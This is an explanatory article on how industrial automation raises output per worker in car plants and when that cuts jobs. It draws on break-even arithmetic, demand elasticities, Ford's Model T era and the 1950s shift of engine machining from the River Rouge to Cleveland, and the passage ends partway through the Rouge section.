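# How automation can raise a car plant's output per worker and shrink its workforce

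## How a plant's headcount depends on output and on labour per car

Automation in car manufacturing means using machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Ford's early factories relied on single-purpose machine tools and conveyors. Later in the twentieth century, carmakers added industrial robots, which engineers can reprogram for new jobs. The car industry uses more of these robots than any other industry. It has 38 per cent of existing robots, according to Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, which summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

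Robots reduce the hours of work that go into each car. Whether a plant then employs fewer people depends on how many cars it makes. That depends on prices, competitors and, if the company has several plants, how head office divides production among them.

### Robots and people in a car plant

Opel Post (2014), a publication of the German carmaker, describes the four shops a car passes through. In the press shop, machines unwind a coil of sheet metal, cut it into plates and stamp the plates into panels. The body shop joins the panels to the underbody, welds on the roof and hangs the doors, fenders and bonnet. The paint shop cleans the body, coats it with phosphate, dips it and seals its seams. Final assembly begins with taking the doors off again so that workers can install the cockpit and everything else that goes inside.

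Welding suits robots well. A teaching case from MHI, an American materials-handling association, puts the number of spot welds in a body at about a thousand, all on stiff metal. Workers loosely fasten the floorpans and side panels together before the welding starts. Final assembly is a different kind of work, as the figures that Jürgens, in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, collected for the years around 1990 make plain:

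| Share of work automated (%) | Japanese carmakers, 1993 | Volkswagen Wolfsburg, 1991 | Average US plant, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press shop | 94 | 95 | no figure |
| Body shop | 91 | 80 | 94 |
| Paint shop | 51 | 80 | 59 |
| Final assembly | 10 | 33 | 1.5 |

The Japanese column covers only the most automated lines at nine companies, so the typical Japanese plant was probably less automated. The percentages usually measure a shop's main activity, such as the share of welds that machines make, and leave out maintenance, material supply and inspection, so a body shop with 90 per cent automation still employs people. At Wolfsburg, manual jobs such as welding and finishing fell from 35 per cent of body-shop jobs in 1978 to 20 per cent in 2015, while jobs tending, feeding and repairing machines rose from 39 to 67 per cent. The 2015 figures cover only the Golf. In assembly, manual jobs fell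 from 73 to 69 per cent over the same period.

Automation of assembly has not increased much since. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, the consultant Werner Geiger puts automation in Western European final assembly at 20 to 35 per cent. Robots there fit windows, wheels and seats, and join the body to the powertrain. BMW's new plant at Debrecen in Hungary uses only human labour for assembly. Two-thirds of car-plant workers work in assembly, according to Harbour, Schmidt and Berking (2018), consultants who study plant efficiency. Michigan Public's *Even In The Robot Age, Manufacturers Need The Human Touch* reports that people also dominate the last of three buildings at Volvo's factory in South Carolina, while the first had 300 robots and 200 people.

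Part of the reason is that many parts are floppy. Fraunhofer IWU's *Project “HAutoMont”*, which the German research institute runs with Volkswagen, concerns a plastic shield on the underside of the ID.3 electric car. The shield is 110 centimetres long, 88 wide and 2 millimetres thick, and it bends when lifted. A worker can position it by feel while the line keeps moving. The experimental system needs vacuum grippers at three points, plus another robot to find each screw hole. If a clip doesn't catch, the cycle leaves little time to try again. Robots also take up more floor space than people, and each new variant of a part may need new tooling.

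Krzywdzinski (2020), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Changes in Occupational Structures in the Automobile Industry*, attributes the low automation of assembly to its many distinct steps and variants. Volkswagen tried to automate more of this work in the 1980s with Hall 54, a partly automated assembly hall for the Golf and Jetta. According to Jürgens, the hall missed its productivity targets, and the company gave up the concept in 1997. Toyota dismantled a similar experiment at its Tahara plant.

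Changing the car may bring better results. The wire harness, the bundle of cables that runs through the vehicle, is notoriously hard to automate because wires change shape when touched. *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?*, published by Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, describes a demonstrator in which engineers redesigned the harness together with the machines and automated about 90 per cent of its production and assembly, up from 10 per cent or less. The research firm Gartner expects at least one carmaker to run a fully automated assembly line before 2030, which would bring automation to the shop where most of the jobs are.

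### The break-even rule

The link between jobs and output is an identity, meaning that it holds by definition:

workers = output ÷ output per worker

If output grows by a fraction *a* and output per worker grows by a fraction *b*, the number of workers is multiplied by (1 + *a*) ÷ (1 + *b*). Headcount therefore falls when output grows more slowly than output per worker, stays the same when the two grow at the same rate, and rises when output grows faster.

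A hypothetical plant has 4,000 workers and builds 200,000 cars a year, or 50 per worker. The company installs robots that eliminate 900 jobs and adds 100 technician jobs to maintain them. The plant now needs 3,200 workers to build the same 200,000 cars, so output per worker rises 25 per cent to 62.5 cars. At that rate, the plant would have to sell 4,000 × 62.5 = 250,000 cars a year to keep all 4,000 workers busy.

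If sales grow by less than that, the plant still ends up with fewer jobs. If they rise 10 per cent, to 220,000 cars, it needs 3,520 workers, 480 fewer than before.

The same 25 per cent rise in output per worker cuts labour per car by 20 per cent. If everyone works 1,600 hours a year, the hours in each car fall from 32 to 25.6. The plant could also avoid job cuts by shortening the working year. The 5.12 million hours of work still needed would keep 4,000 people employed at 1,280 hours each, if the company and the workers could agree on who pays for the shorter year.

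The identity alone does not show why output per worker rises. Managers may have reorganised the work, designers may have made the car easier to build, or the company may have dropped some variants or bought in parts it used to make. Jürgens lists all of these as reasons why it is so hard to isolate the effect of automation over long periods. Making more variants has tended to lower output per worker by adding assembly work.

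Weak sales make it even harder to tell how many job losses automation caused. Suppose the invented plant gets its robots just as sales drop to 180,000 cars. It now needs 2,880 people, 1,120 fewer than before. If the effect of the robots is counted first, they account for 800 of the lost posts and the sales slump for 320. If the slump is counted first, it accounts for 400, because productivity is still at the old level, and the robots account for the other 720. Both calculations are correct, so any claim that automation caused a given number of losses depends on an assumption about what the plant would have looked like without it, and that assumption should be stated.

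### How far lower prices can help

Automation can bring about some of the extra sales itself, by making cars cheaper. The question is how many.

Assume that labour is 15 per cent of the cost of a car, that the company passes the whole saving on to buyers, and that the robots cost nothing. A 20 per cent saving on 15 per cent of cost lowers the price by 3 per cent. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in sales that follows a one per cent fall in price. (Economists usually write it with a minus sign, since price and sales move in opposite directions; only its size matters in what follows.) If the elasticity, *e*, stays constant along the demand curve, sales after the price cut are 0.97 to the power −*e* times what they were. Keeping every job requires that multiple to be 1.25, so:

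*e* = ln(1.25) ÷ −ln(0.97) = 0.2231 ÷ 0.0305 ≈ 7.3

Dividing 25 by 3 would give 8.3, which is too high because the gains from a series of small price cuts compound. For small improvements in productivity, the break-even elasticity is about one divided by labour's share of cost, here 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7. When labour is a smaller share of cost, the same percentage saving in labour lowers the car's price less and so sells fewer extra cars.

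A share of 15 per cent is high for an assembly plant alone. Schmidt, Hirsch and Wong, in *Why Automakers Need To Focus On Labor Cost Per Vehicle*, use data on more than 250 assembly plants to put average labour cost per vehicle in 2024 at $1,341 for US manufacturers, $3,307 for German premium makers and $585 for Chinese ones. At an illustrative car price of $30,000, $1,341 is about 4.5 per cent. A 20 per cent saving in labour would then cut the price by less than 1 per cent, and the break-even elasticity would be about 25. A share of 15 per cent makes more sense if it includes labour in engine and parts plants, but then the robots would have to save labour in those plants too.

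Buyers of new cars as a group are nowhere near that responsive. Leard and Wu (2023), in *New Passenger Vehicle Demand Elasticities*, estimated an elasticity of 0.5 for the whole US new-vehicle market, with a range from 0.2 for the richest households to 0.84 for the poorest. Earlier estimates are not far off: 0.34 in Leard (2022), in *Estimating Consumer Substitution between New and Used Passenger Vehicles*, and 0.87 in McCarthy (1996), in *Market Price and Income Elasticities of New Vehicles Demand*, which used a survey of people who bought cars in 1989. (When few households owned a car, as in the early years of the Model T, price cuts had a much larger pool of new buyers to reach.)

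Demand for a single model responds much more to price than demand for new cars as a whole, because a buyer who is set on having a new car may still readily switch models. Leard and Wu estimate an average elasticity of 4.85 for a single model, nearly ten times the market figure. They used a survey of nearly 250,000 US households, many of which named the vehicle they had most seriously considered besides the one they got. Only about 9 per cent of those second choices were used cars, so a company that cuts the price of one model wins most of its extra buyers from other new models, including its own.

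Applied to the invented plant and its 3 per cent price cut, these elasticities give the following results:

| Elasticity | Cars sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 200,000 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 (whole US market) | 203,000 | 3,250 |
| 4.85 (average single model) | 231,800 | 3,710 |
| 7.3 (break-even) | 250,000 | 4,000 |

Even a plant that builds the average model would lose about 290 jobs. *Demand, Competition and Public Policy in the Automobile Industry* (Van Biesebroeck and Verboven, 2025) reviews three decades of research on car demand, and the elasticities it lists for individual models mostly lie between 3 and 8, with a few above 10. So a plant that builds a very price-sensitive model could, on paper, automate and keep everyone.

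It would need its rivals not to respond, though. If they buy the same robots and cut their prices by the same 3 per cent, no company gains much market share, so the relevant elasticity is the market's 0.5 and our plant recovers 50 of its 800 lost posts. If the rivals do not respond, the posts it saves come largely at the expense of workers who build other cars. The assumptions so far are also all favourable to the workforce, because real robots cost money and a company may keep some of the saving as profit.

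### Line speed and the choice of plant

Even if the orders arrive, the plant may be unable to build the cars. In the 1910s, Ford's engineers settled on an assembly line that finishes one car a minute, and Jürgens notes that this pace remains a benchmark. Running two eight-hour shifts without stoppages, such a line builds 960 cars a day, or 230,400 in a year of 240 working days. A plant with one line can therefore build 200,000 cars a year comfortably, but building 250,000 would require more working days, a third shift or a second line, and the body and paint shops would have to keep up. Ford met the same limit at its Highland Park factory in Detroit and put in several lines side by side, which it could start up or shut down as demand changed.

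A third shift costs far less than a new line, so a plant's capacity limits its output less strictly than it seems to. Pedro Pacheco of Gartner told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that many plants in Western Europe already have more capacity than they need, and that this is one reason they see little urgency in automating assembly.

A plant's output also depends on where the company builds the extra cars. After the Second World War, Ford assigned particular models to particular plants, and a plant in that position depends entirely on the sales of its own models. Head office may give a successful model to a second site where wages are lower. For the three Detroit carmakers, Oliver Wyman's *Automakers Make Tweaks Not Strategic Reversals With Tariffs* puts labour cost per vehicle in the United States at five times the Mexican figure. A plant can also gain work while the company's total sales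 stay flat, because another plant has lost a model or closed.

### Displacement and productivity effects

Economists call the loss of work when machines take over people's tasks the displacement effect. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour when lower costs lead to more output or spending. In the invented plant, the 900 posts that the robots removed are displacement. If the price cut then lifts sales to 231,800 cars, the about 510 posts regained are the productivity effect at that site. The 100 technicians are a bit different, since they do tasks that did not exist before.

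Acemoglu and Restrepo built their framework for studying automation around this division of tasks between machines and people. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) they argue that automation always reduces labour's share of the value a business adds, and that it may reduce demand for labour even as it raises productivity. The work created by higher productivity need not make up for the work that machines take over. A robot that is only slightly more productive than the worker it replaces is bad for employment, because it displaces as much labour as a much better robot would but saves too little money to create work anywhere.

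Much of the productivity effect may also occur outside the plant. Someone who pays 3 per cent less for a car can spend the savings on a holiday, which benefits the hotel but not the car worker.

### Whose jobs the figures count

Companies usually report headcount as the number of people they employ directly at a site. Total site employment also includes agency staff and contractors. The two figures can diverge even if the machinery doesn't change.

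If the invented plant outsources its internal deliveries to a logistics firm before any robots arrive, 300 employees might move to that firm's payroll while doing the same work at the same site. The plant's headcount drops from 4,000 to 3,700, and output per direct employee rises from 50 cars to 54, an 8 per cent gain in measured productivity without any new technology. Total site employment is still 4,000. If the company instead buys finished modules from a supplier across town, both headcount and total site employment fall, although much of the work continues at the supplier. If a plant cuts its agency workers first, its headcount stays steady while total site employment falls.

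These corrections can be large. *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2012) estimated that workers from staffing firms added 9.2 per cent to US manufacturing employment in 2006, up from 2.3 per cent in 1989. Official statistics count these workers in the temporary help industry even when they work next to the factory's own employees. The same economists' *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services* (2006) attributed to this kind of outsourcing half a percentage point of measured annual productivity growth in manufacturing from 1989 to 2000 and again from 2001 to 2004. An update, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*, found that it also inflated productivity growth between 2007 and 2015. Some declines in factory employment "may be illusory", according to the Chicago Fed's *Manufacturing jobs, increasingly undercounted*. The figures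 cover manufacturing as a whole, so they cannot correct the numbers for any one car plant, but they are a good reason to check who is included in a plant's headcount before interpreting a fall in it.

How the posts disappear also matters to the people in them. In a layoff, the company ends or suspends the employment of people who would otherwise have stayed. Under attrition, it does not replace people who retire or leave. If 5 per cent of the invented plant's workers leave each year and the company hires nobody, headcount falls from 4,000 to 3,200 in a little over four years with no dismissals. Toyota's regular employees have job security for life in practice. At Volkswagen, according to Jürgens, workers did not fear redundancy from automation because they had strong job protection and a powerful works council, the employees' elected body. Such protections keep current employees in work,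 but the plant can still cut jobs through attrition, and the loss then falls on younger people in the area whom it would once have hired.

The effect on employment can also depend on whether one counts jobs at a plant, a company, an industry or a wider area. A plant may lose 800 jobs while its company adds as many at another. A company may automate, win customers and grow while its competitors shrink. Brown reports that French manufacturers that adopted robots became more productive and more profitable, yet employment across their industries fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot reduces employment in its local area by about six workers, including those in shops and services that depend on factory wages. Their estimate for the United States as a whole is smaller, about 3.3 workers per robot, because other places gain from cheaper goods and from robot owners' added income.

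## The Model T and the US car industry: when productivity added jobs and when it cut them

The best-known productivity gain in car manufacturing came with a large rise in employment. In 1913 Henry Ford's engineers installed moving assembly lines at Highland Park, the Detroit factory that built the Model T. About 14,000 people worked there that year, and nearly 33,000 in 1916.

### Highland Park from 1909 to 1920

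The first moving line made magnetos, which supplied the spark for the engine. Engineers then extended the method to engines, transmissions and, in August 1913, whole chassis, according to *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops*, published by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. That summer a chassis took 12.5 hours of labour to assemble. By December it took 2 hours and 38 minutes (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, *The Model T*, 2025), and by early 1914 it took 93 minutes, according to the museum.

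That is a fall of 88 per cent, but only in final assembly. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, note that most of Ford's production workers were not yet on an assembly line in late 1913. Williams, Haslam and Williams (1992) estimate that Ford cut the labour hours needed to build a whole car by two-thirds between 1909 and 1919.

| Year | Cars built | Price ($) | Headcount | Cars per worker |
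|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 10,660 | 950 | 1,655 | 6 |
| 1911 | 34,528 | 780 | 3,976 | 9 |
| 1913 | 170,211 | 600 | 14,366 | 12 |
| 1914 | 260,722 | 550 | 12,880 | 20 |
| 1915 | 308,213 | 490 | 18,892 | 16 |
| 1916 | about 500,000 | 440 | 32,702 | 15 |
| 1920 | over 900,000 | 507 | 63,568 | 14 |

The headcounts come from The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Employment Totals by Year*. The prices come from Raff and Summers, except the 1909 price, which is from DocsTeach's *Ford Assembly Line*. Most of the output figures come from Eli and colleagues, but the 1911 figure is from Encyclopedia.com's *Model T*, and the 1915 and 1916 figures are from Radford University's *Employees Leaving Ford Motor Company Factory, Detroit, Michigan*.

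The last column is approximate. The headcount covers only Highland Park up to 1918, but all of Ford's US employees in 1920. Ford also changed its accounting year, so "1914" can mean different months. The Henry Ford's *1914 Ford Model T Touring Car Parked on Street* puts output that year at just over 202,000 cars, which matches a ten-month accounting year. DocsTeach gives 308,162, almost exactly Radford University's figure for 1915. At the pace of the ten-month figure, Ford was building about 19 cars per worker a year in 1914, still far more than in 1913.

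Between 1909 and 1913, Ford's output grew sixteenfold while output per worker nearly doubled, so its workforce grew almost ninefold. Most of this growth came before Ford introduced the assembly line.

Ford's headcount fell in 1914, the first full year of the assembly line. Raff and Summers cite a contemporary comparison in which Ford made 15 per cent more cars a day than in 1913 with about 14 per cent fewer workers. By the break-even rule, output per worker must have risen by about 34 per cent (1.15 ÷ 0.86), more than twice as fast as output. Ford could shrink its workforce with few layoffs by hiring fewer replacements. So many workers quit in 1913 that it had to hire about 50,000 to maintain a workforce of fewer than 14,000, and in 1914 it laid off only 385.

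Some of the 1914 gain came from harder work. In January Ford introduced a minimum wage of five dollars a day, which doubled most workers' pay. A production foreman later recalled that managers wanted twice as much work in return, and that "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines."

Demand then caught up, and output nearly doubled from 1914 to 1916. Headcount rose two and a half times, so output per worker fell, probably because Ford was making more of the car itself. Materials for a chassis cost $122 in December 1913 and $99 a year later, while labour costs rose from $17 to $24. Raff and Summers take the fall in material costs as evidence that Ford had begun making parts it used to buy, and Williams and colleagues also find that it built more of each car. At 1914's output per worker, Ford would have needed about 24,700 people to build 500,000 cars, so higher sales explain most of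 the growth in headcount.

### Why the price fell so far

The assembly line's labour savings paid for only a small part of the price cuts. The line saved about ten hours of work on each chassis, worth around $3 at the old wage of roughly $2.50 a day. The price of the car fell by $50 between 1913 and 1914 alone, and by more than half after inflation between 1910 and 1915. Ford also had special-purpose machine tools, parts that fitted without skilled filing, and a factory laid out to reduce movement, and its profit margin of 31 per cent of sales left plenty of room to cut prices.

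At the hypothetical plant in the previous section, only labour got cheaper, and the price fell by 3 per cent. A company that improves nearly every stage of production can cut its price much further, so it can keep its workforce even if buyers respond much less strongly to each 1 per cent cut.

Ford also had an enormous number of potential customers. In 1909 there was one car for every 300 Americans. More than half of the cars sold in 1908 cost over $1,375, while a manufacturing worker earned about $518 a year. By around 1913 the Model T accounted for 96 per cent of cars sold for less than $600.

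For employment in the industry, it matters a great deal whether these buyers were new to the market. In 1914 all other US carmakers together built 286,770 cars with 66,350 employees, or about four cars each. If a hundred buyers had switched from those companies to Ford, the work for about 23 people would have disappeared and Ford would have needed only five. (This exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because many of the other cars were larger and more elaborate.)

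Eli and colleagues find that the Model T mostly expanded the market. Between 1908 and 1915, the number of cars per person rose by 840 per cent in the least rural quarter of states and by 2,050 per cent in the most rural quarter. In 1923, counties that were more rural had more Model Ts per person, but no more cars of other makes. The economists acknowledge that farmers might have taken up the car in the 1910s anyway, but contemporary accounts also describe the Model T as opening a new market.

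Besides its low price, the Model T attracted buyers because it was light, sat high enough for unpaved roads, and was simple enough for farmers to repair. But it sold less well where it cost more, and outside the United States its price was roughly 20 to 150 per cent higher. In Canada it outsold all other cars combined in 1914, yet Canadians owned only about half as many cars per person as Americans.

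### Bessen's explanation

In *Automation and Jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2017) argues that the Model T years were one stage in a pattern common to manufacturing. He studied cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles in the United States. In all three, employment rose for decades while productivity grew quickly, then fell while productivity kept growing. Bessen attributes the change to demand. A lower price brings in many new buyers when most people can't afford a product, but few once most people have as much of it as they want.

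In his model, each possible use of a product has a value to the buyer, and people buy for every use worth more than the price. Let *F*(*p*) be the share of uses worth less than price *p*. Demand is then 1 − *F*(*p*), as a fraction of the most that people would ever buy. The model also assumes competitive markets in which price equals the wage divided by output per worker:

*p* = *w* ÷ *A*

If the wage stays the same and output per worker, *A*, doubles, the price halves. Employment is demand divided by *A*, and for a small rise in productivity:

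percentage change in employment = (*e* − 1) × percentage change in productivity

where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. Employment grows if *e* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

A hypothetical example shows how this makes jobs rise and then fall. Suppose ten million households might each buy one car this year, and the highest prices they would pay are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000.

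| Price ($) | Elasticity | Cars sold (millions) | Cars per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 667,000 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 7.5 | 15 | 500,000 |

As the price falls from $1,500 to $1,000, sales double while output per worker rises by half, so the industry hires. As the price falls further to $500, output per worker doubles but sales rise only by half, so the industry cuts all the jobs it added. Employment peaks when half the households have bought a car. Bessen proves that other common distributions of values, including the normal and lognormal, also give an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

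His threshold of 1 is far below the invented plant's 7.3 because he assumes that the price falls at the same rate as labour per car, as if every other cost did too. That assumption is reasonable over a century, in which suppliers also improve, and it fits Ford in the 1910s fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what will happen when one plant buys robots.

### How well the model fits cars

Bessen measured output in yards of cloth, tons of steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He divided output by the hours production workers worked to get productivity, then estimated the demand curve that best fitted sales per person.

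| Industry | Elasticity at start | Elasticity at end | Annual growth in output per hour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9 |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4 |

The growth rates cover 1820–1995 for textiles, 1860–1982 for steel and 1910–2007 for motor vehicles. Productivity grew more slowly in car manufacturing than in textiles, yet employment grew faster, which supports Bessen's argument that buyers' response matters more than the speed of technical change. The model tracks car industry employment well, except for a slump in the Great Depression and a surge during the Second World War.

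The figure of 6.77 is only a rough estimate. Bessen took car output for 1910 from Wikipedia and estimated employment for that year from a 1 per cent sample of the census. He also had no suitable series for car prices, so the elasticity measures how sales responded to output per hour rather than to price. As a check, he replaced productivity with the calendar year. The predictions for textiles and steel hardly changed, but those for cars changed more, mainly in 1910.

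Ford's own figures imply a lower elasticity, about 3.4. Between 1911 and 1916 the inflation-adjusted price of a Model T fell by 54 per cent and output rose 14.5 times. Even this probably exaggerates the effect of price, since Ford was also adding dealers and improving the car. But all these estimates are well above 1, so demand was elastic in the 1910s whichever is right.

The 2007 estimate is easier to check. It is below the elasticity of 0.5 that Leard and Wu found for the whole US new-vehicle market, and both are below 1. At elasticities this low, higher productivity reduces employment even if the price falls as much as Bessen assumes.

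### Rival explanations

Other economists put more weight on the rate of productivity growth. William Baumol argued in 1967 that manufacturing's share of employment falls because its productivity grows faster than that of services. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation adds jobs only if it raises productivity enough. In *Automation and jobs*, a summary for the policy website VoxEU, Bessen replies that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates whether employment was rising or falling.

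This reply is less convincing for cars, because the industry's productivity grew faster in the early decades, when employment was also growing. The Model T years therefore fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's account as well as Bessen's. The two accounts also differ on what automation does. Bessen models technology as making each worker more productive and treats complete replacement as rare, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo start from the displacement effect.

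Rising incomes are another possible cause of the boom in car sales. Bessen argues that falling prices mattered more, and the figures for cotton support this, since output per hour rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011 while income per person rose 30-fold. The figures for cars don't support it, because income per person grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1860 and 2011, while the number of cars produced per hour of work grew by only 1.4 per cent a year. However, counting cars without adjusting for quality understates the productivity gain, since a car from 2007 is far better than a Model T.

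Bessen also tested his theory on computers. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing industries and a weak gain elsewhere. But when Bessen used the share of desk jobs in each industry to separate the effect of computers from other causes, the loss in manufacturing disappeared, so the test offers at most weak support for his theory.

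The model also leaves out the industries that a new product destroys. US production of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. Employment figures for the car industry do not include the people who had made these vehicles.

### Imports, offshoring and outsourcing

Even with the right elasticity, productivity and demand explain only part of the change in US car industry jobs, because some of the cars Americans buy are imported. If net imports equal a third of domestic production, US plants build only three-quarters of the cars sold and, at a given level of productivity, need a quarter fewer workers than if they built them all. Bessen corrects for this in his employment estimates. For textiles and steel, he also separates the effect of technology and demand from that of trade and other causes. Technology and demand account for 71 per cent of the textile jobs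 lost between 1950 and 2011, but only 35 per cent of those lost after 1995. He gives no such breakdown for cars.

Ford's headcount has also changed sharply for reasons other than productivity. Its US workforce fell by 72 per cent between 1929 and 1933, during the Depression. It peaked at 256,614 in 1978, then fell 39 per cent to 155,900 over the next four years. At Bessen's long-run rate, four years of productivity growth would reduce labour per car by about 5 per cent, so nearly all of that drop must have had other causes. By 2009 Ford employed 74,000 people in the United States and Canada, and by 2014 that number had risen to 90,000.

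Carmakers can also move work abroad or out of the parent company. General Motors' components plant in Rochester, New York, lost about a third of its hourly workforce when the company offshored parts production, according to Wayne State University's *Marick Masters on job loss due to automaker transition to EVs*. Wayne State University's *Marick Masters on GM use of lower-paid employees to stay competitive* describes how GM added US jobs at a subsidiary and a battery joint venture, where many workers earned less than GM's traditional union employees. In the 1910s, Ford instead brought parts production in-house, and its headcount rose faster than its output.

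### Labour hours since the 1980s

Marick Masters, a business professor at Wayne State, told Crain's Detroit Business that vehicle assembly takes 50 to 70 per cent fewer labour hours than in the 1980s, according to Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots* (June 2026). Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift* applies the same percentages to the hours "needed to produce a vehicle", which could include engines and other parts.

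If the starting point is 1985, a 50 per cent fall by 2026 requires output per hour to grow by 1.7 per cent a year, and a 70 per cent fall requires 3 per cent. Bessen's average of 1.4 per cent would give a fall of 43 per cent. That average ends in 2007 and includes the rapid gains of the early decades, so it isn't conclusive, but it makes the lower end of Masters's range much more plausible than the upper end, at least for the industry as a whole.

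Assembly plants could have reached the upper end partly by buying more finished parts from suppliers. Suppose a plant used 40 hours per car in 1985 and uses 16 now, a fall of 60 per cent. If suppliers have taken over work that still needs 6 hours, the real saving is 18 hours, or 45 per cent. The plant's managers and Masters could both accurately report the 60 per cent fall, even though more than a tenth of the original work would have moved to suppliers.

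A true halving of labour per car would still have a large effect on jobs. With Bessen's late-period elasticity of 0.15, and prices falling as far as his model assumes, doubling output per hour raises sales per person by only 11 per cent. The industry would then need about 45 per cent fewer hours of work per head of population. Population growth would offset some of that loss, and rising imports would add to it.

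## Ford moves engine production from the River Rouge to Cleveland in the 1950s

In the early 1950s Ford moved much of its engine production from the River Rouge complex in Dearborn, near Detroit, to a new plant in the Cleveland suburb of Brook Park, Ohio. The Rouge's workforce fell from about 85,000 in 1945 to about 30,000 in 1960. The new plant needed far fewer people to machine an engine block, but rough estimates suggest that engine automation explains at most about a quarter of the jobs the Rouge lost by 1954, and probably much less. Some histories nevertheless blame automation for the whole decline.

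### How a transfer line worked

An engine block is the heavy casting that holds the cylinders. It leaves the foundry rough, so machine tools must mill its faces flat, bore the cylinders, and drill and thread the bolt holes. On older lines, workers loaded the block into each machine, took it out after the cut and passed it to the next.

A transfer machine carries out many of these operations in a single row of stations:

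1. A bar or conveyor pushes every block in the row forward by one station.
2. Pins and clamps fix each block in position.
3. The tools at all the stations cut at the same time, each doing a different job.
4. The tools draw back, the clamps open, and the bar pushes the blocks on again.

One block comes off the end in every cycle, so the slowest station sets the pace. Other devices carry blocks from one machine to the next. The Henry Ford's January 1952 photograph *Two-Directional Automation Device at the Ford Motor Company Cleveland Engine Plant* shows one of these devices at Brook Park. The historians Nevins and Hill show the central control unit for the block and cylinder-head lines in *The "electric brain" which directs the automated lines*. People still had to watch the machines, change worn tools and deal with breakdowns.

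Ford's manufacturing chief, Delmar Harder, coined the word "automation" for this automatic loading, unloading and movement of parts, according to the historian Hounshell (1999), in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*. Harder set up an Automation Department in 1947. The department could install a device only if it cost less than $3,000 and paid for itself within a year. *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (GilPress, 2013) quotes Hounshell as putting that limit at 10 to 15 per cent more than a car worker's annual wage. In practice, each device therefore had to replace at least one worker.

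Engineers built each transfer machine around one part and could not reprogram it, as they can a robot, when the product changed. According to Hounshell's *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000), this became a problem when carmakers began competing on horsepower in the 1950s, because the machines could not accommodate even minor changes to an engine's design. Late in the decade, the industry turned to "building-block automation" to make them more flexible.

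Such specialised equipment is worth its cost only if a plant makes many copies of the same part. In November 1949 Ford's executives approved two new engine plants, one for each car division, but a month later they chose a single plant that would make 4,000 to 4,500 engines a day. The minutes don't record why, but Hounshell suggests that Ford was returning to its old preference for large factories with the lowest possible cost per engine.

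### From 117 workers to 41

Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, told a congressional hearing in 1955 that 41 workers on a new automatic engine-block line did a job that had once required 117, according to Time's *AUTOMATION*. Rise Up Detroit's *Jobs and Unemployment*, a local history, gives the output as 154 blocks an hour for both crews.

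| | Old line | Automated line |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 117 | 41 |
| Blocks per hour | 154 | 154 |
| Blocks per worker per hour | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Minutes of work per block | 45.6 | 16.0 |

Labour per engine block fell by 65 per cent, so output per worker rose to about 2.9 times its old level. At the new output per worker, Ford would have had to machine about 440 blocks an hour to keep all 117 people on this work.

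MotorCities, a Michigan heritage organisation, applies the same numbers to complete engines, which can't be right. In the 1970s, about 4,500 workers at the first Cleveland plant made up to 4,000 engines a day, according to the Associated Press article *Ford revs up idled engine factory*. With eight-hour shifts, that is nine hours of work per engine, and the 16 minutes on the automated line would be only 3 per cent of it. The rest went into work such as making crankshafts, cylinder heads and other parts, assembly and maintenance. Reuther's comparison doesn't show how much labour Ford saved on that work.

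### Why Ford built the plant in Ohio

Ford could have put the same machines in Dearborn. Its studies for the engine plant and for a stamping plant it was building in Buffalo, New York, found that Detroit was the cheapest location.

Hounshell attributes the decision to build elsewhere mainly to strikes. Executives wanted the Rouge to supply no more than half of the company's needs for any component, so that a stoppage there would do less damage. Ford had lost 1.7 million working days to a 24-day strike in May 1949, when it could not build enough cars to meet demand. The workers had struck over the speed of the lines, and the settlement barred managers from changing it during a working day.

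Battista (2024), in *Deindustrialization of Detroit*, puts more weight on wages and taxes. He cites a 1961 survey of Michigan manufacturers in which 32 per cent of those considering a move named labour costs and union power, and 20 per cent named taxes. The first answer combines two motives, so it doesn't show whether high wages or strikes mattered more. Ford's cost comparison is also limited because it left out differences in wages and labour efficiency, as the company's executive vice-president, Ernest Breech, noted on his copy. Even so, Ford had an explicit policy of reducing its dependence on the Rouge, and under that policy it would have moved work out of Dearborn even without transfer machines.

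The 1949 plan was to keep building the existing V-8 engine at the Rouge, in a refurbished building. Ford later opened an automated engine plant in Dearborn and others in Lima, Ohio, and Windsor, Ontario. MotorCities may therefore overstate the transfer when it says that all Ford and Mercury engine production had moved to Cleveland by 1954.

### How much of the Rouge's decline was due to automation

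MotorCities and Rise Up Detroit both report that employment at the Rouge fell from 85,000 in 1945 to 54,000 in 1954 and 30,000 in 1960. Rise Up Detroit attributes the whole fall to automation, while MotorCities attributes much of it to automation and the dispersal of production together.

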